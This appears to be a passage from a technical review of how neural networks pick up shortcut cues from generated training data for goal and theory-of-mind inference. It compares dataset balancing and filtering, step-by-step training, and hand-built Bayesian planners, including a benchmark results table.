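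Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing a dataset too little leaves cues behind, while balancing it too much removes what the model should learn. In their exclusive or (XOR) example, the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Neither input predicts the answer alone, but together they determine it. If the data were balanced so that no combination of inputs predicted the answer either, the model would have nothing to learn.

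The table of red and blue balls has the same structure. Neither the world nor the path alone predicts the goal, but the two together do. A filter strong enough to combine them would predict the goal in all four examples and discard every one.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also think that some correlations are valid priors worth keeping. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and a model should assume so when it knows nothing else. They recommend teaching models to abstain or ask when the context is insufficient, rather than removing such assumptions from the training data. However, their argument is strongest against complete balancing, and they acknowledge that partial balancing can improve generalization.

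A programmer can also choose in advance which prior the data should have, and stop filtering once a blind classifier does no better than guessing from that prior. But filtering is probably more useful for finding errors in the generator than for repairing its output. If the goal is farther away in 80% of worlds and the programmer wants 50%, filtering would discard 60 of every 100 episodes, while changing the placement code would discard none.

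Filtering the test data is riskier. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) applies AFLite to evaluation sets without limiting how many examples it can remove per round, and the first round often removes many. With the lopsided generator, a filter based on the layout could leave only the episodes in which the agent wants the near object, and even the reference posterior gets those wrong.

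### Training on intermediate steps

Changing the training target may also stop a network from using a cue that remains in the data. On the logic puzzles, the model that Enström and colleagues trained to write whole proofs still relied on cues, but the one that learned single steps largely avoided them.

The single-step model receives the current facts and rules and outputs the next rule to apply. A separate program checks the rule, adds its conclusion to the facts and returns the updated puzzle to the model. This repeats until the model labels the question true or false. The model got at least 99.8% right on every test set, whichever puzzles it was trained on.

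The number of rules helps a network predict whether a statement is provable, but it doesn't indicate which rule applies next. By the final step, the model only has to check whether the statement is already among the facts or whether any applicable rules remain, so the rule count is of little use.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the smaller steps from that of the checking program. The program rarely had to reject a rule, so its corrections can't explain much of the gain. But it also kept track of the facts, which the whole-proof model had to do itself. Dividing the 840,000 puzzles into steps also produced almost four million training examples.

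The language models trained on ExploreToM stories also wrote out their reasoning, but their reward depended on the final answer and the format. A model trained that way can still earn the reward through a shortcut. In Enström and colleagues' method, by contrast, every step has its own correct output.

A reward-inference generator could supply similar labels, because it specifies how its agents plan. For each candidate goal, the network would learn how likely an agent with that goal is to make the observed move. A separate program would multiply these probabilities along the path and combine the result with a prior over goals. An agent's moves toward a given goal don't depend on how often the generator picks that goal, so learning that frequency wouldn't improve the network's predictions. The user could also change the prior without retraining the network.

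This remains untested, and it wouldn't remove the simulated agents' habits, which are part of the move probabilities. Small errors can also accumulate. If the network overstates the evidence for one goal by 10% at every move, the odds will be almost seven times too high after 20 moves.

### Building the planner into the model

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues went further and wrote the whole model of the agent by hand. In their Bayesian model for the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, each agent has preferences over objects and a level of efficiency. In every trial, the agent picks a goal according to its preferences and moves toward it with Boltzmann-rational mistakes. The model infers the agent's goal and efficiency from its observed moves, then carries what it learns into the next trial. An ending is surprising if it sharply changes the inferred goal or efficiency, or if the model can't explain the agent's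 movements.

The table compares its score on each task with the best score from any of the neural networks discussed earlier. No single network achieved all of these best scores.

| Task | Bayesian model | Best network |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | 99.7 | 80.8 |
| Multi-agent | 99.2 | 74.9 |
| Inaccessible goal | 99.7 | 85.8 |
| Efficiency: path control | 94.9 | 99.2 |
| Efficiency: time control | 97.2 | 100.0 |
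| Efficiency: irrational agent | 96.6 | 85.7 |
| Instrumental: no barrier | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Instrumental: irrelevant barrier | 97.0 | 91.9 |
| Instrumental: blocking barrier | 99.7 | 83.5 |

The model does well on every task, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues supplied much of what the networks had to learn:

- The model reads the positions of objects and agents from data files, not from video.
- It knows how agents move and that a key removes a barrier.
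- It assumes that goals are objects and that agents plan short paths to them, at one of five levels of efficiency.
- It assumes that agents know which objects are out of reach and choose among the others.
- Its priors treat all objects as equally attractive and favor efficient agents over random ones.
- Its measures of surprise have weights that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tuned on 220 synthetic episodes, with some adjusted by hand. These episodes included implausible endings, which the benchmark's training data lack.

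The preference score is therefore less impressive than it looks. The task is meant to distinguish a preference for an object from a preference for a location, but this model can't represent a preference for a location. If an agent always went to the left, whatever was there, the model would infer that the agent liked both objects about equally.

The advantage is that the model learns almost nothing from a generator, so it can't pick up the generator's placement rules or goal frequencies. Its errors come from its assumptions instead. The efficiency setting allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones.

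A network can also have part of the structure built in and learn the rest. Evans and colleagues' PossibleWorldNet evaluates both formulas in many random "worlds" and combines the results, which mirrors the definition of entailment, but it has to learn what the logical symbols mean. It scored 98.6% on the standard test set, against 77.8% for the next best network and 56.8% for a transformer. All of them trained on the same matched data, so removing most of the cues was not enough to bring the others to the same accuracy.

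### More variety, fewer cues or more structure?

Aru and colleagues favor varied, open-ended environments such as XLand. They compare current tasks to teaching children theory of mind by repeating the Sally-Anne test, which nobody would do. The best objection is that a program generates the environment and varies only what its programmer thought to vary. Aru and colleagues partly accept that variety has limits. They write that new or more complex tasks won't remove shortcuts on their own, and that networks may also need built-in biases like infants' tendency to attend to faces and hands. They also note that no one knows whether XLand's agents learned any theory of mind.

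Zhang and colleagues are more pessimistic because removing many cues together is difficult, but the difficulty comes from doing it by discarding examples. Matched sets remove every cue confined to one part of the input without anyone having to list them, and training on single steps worked even with the cues still in the data. NeuroSAT also learned a search procedure from yes-or-no labels alone. Zhang and colleagues could answer that cues in combinations of parts survive matching, and that the planted contradictions misled the same kind of network as NeuroSAT. They are probably right that no dataset will be free of cues, but a network can learn the right procedure from data that contains them.

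Building in a planner avoids having to learn planning from examples that contain artifacts. But the planner may be wrong, as Shah and colleagues' exact planner was about noisy demonstrators. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also acknowledge that hand-written models become harder to build as environments and goals become more complex. Learning from generated data doesn't avoid wrong assumptions, though, because the generator contains a planner too, and an inferrer trained on its data will learn any wrong assumption in that planner. People can at least find and change such an assumption in a hand-written model.

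The three approaches suit different parts of the problem. The programmer controls the worlds completely, so matching is the natural way to remove shortcuts based on placement and path length. The rules of movement are often known, and then there is little reason to make a network learn them. How people plan and make mistakes is much less certain, so variety is most valuable in the agent population. A programmer could combine all three approaches by running many kinds of planner in matched worlds and training the network only on the probability of each move.
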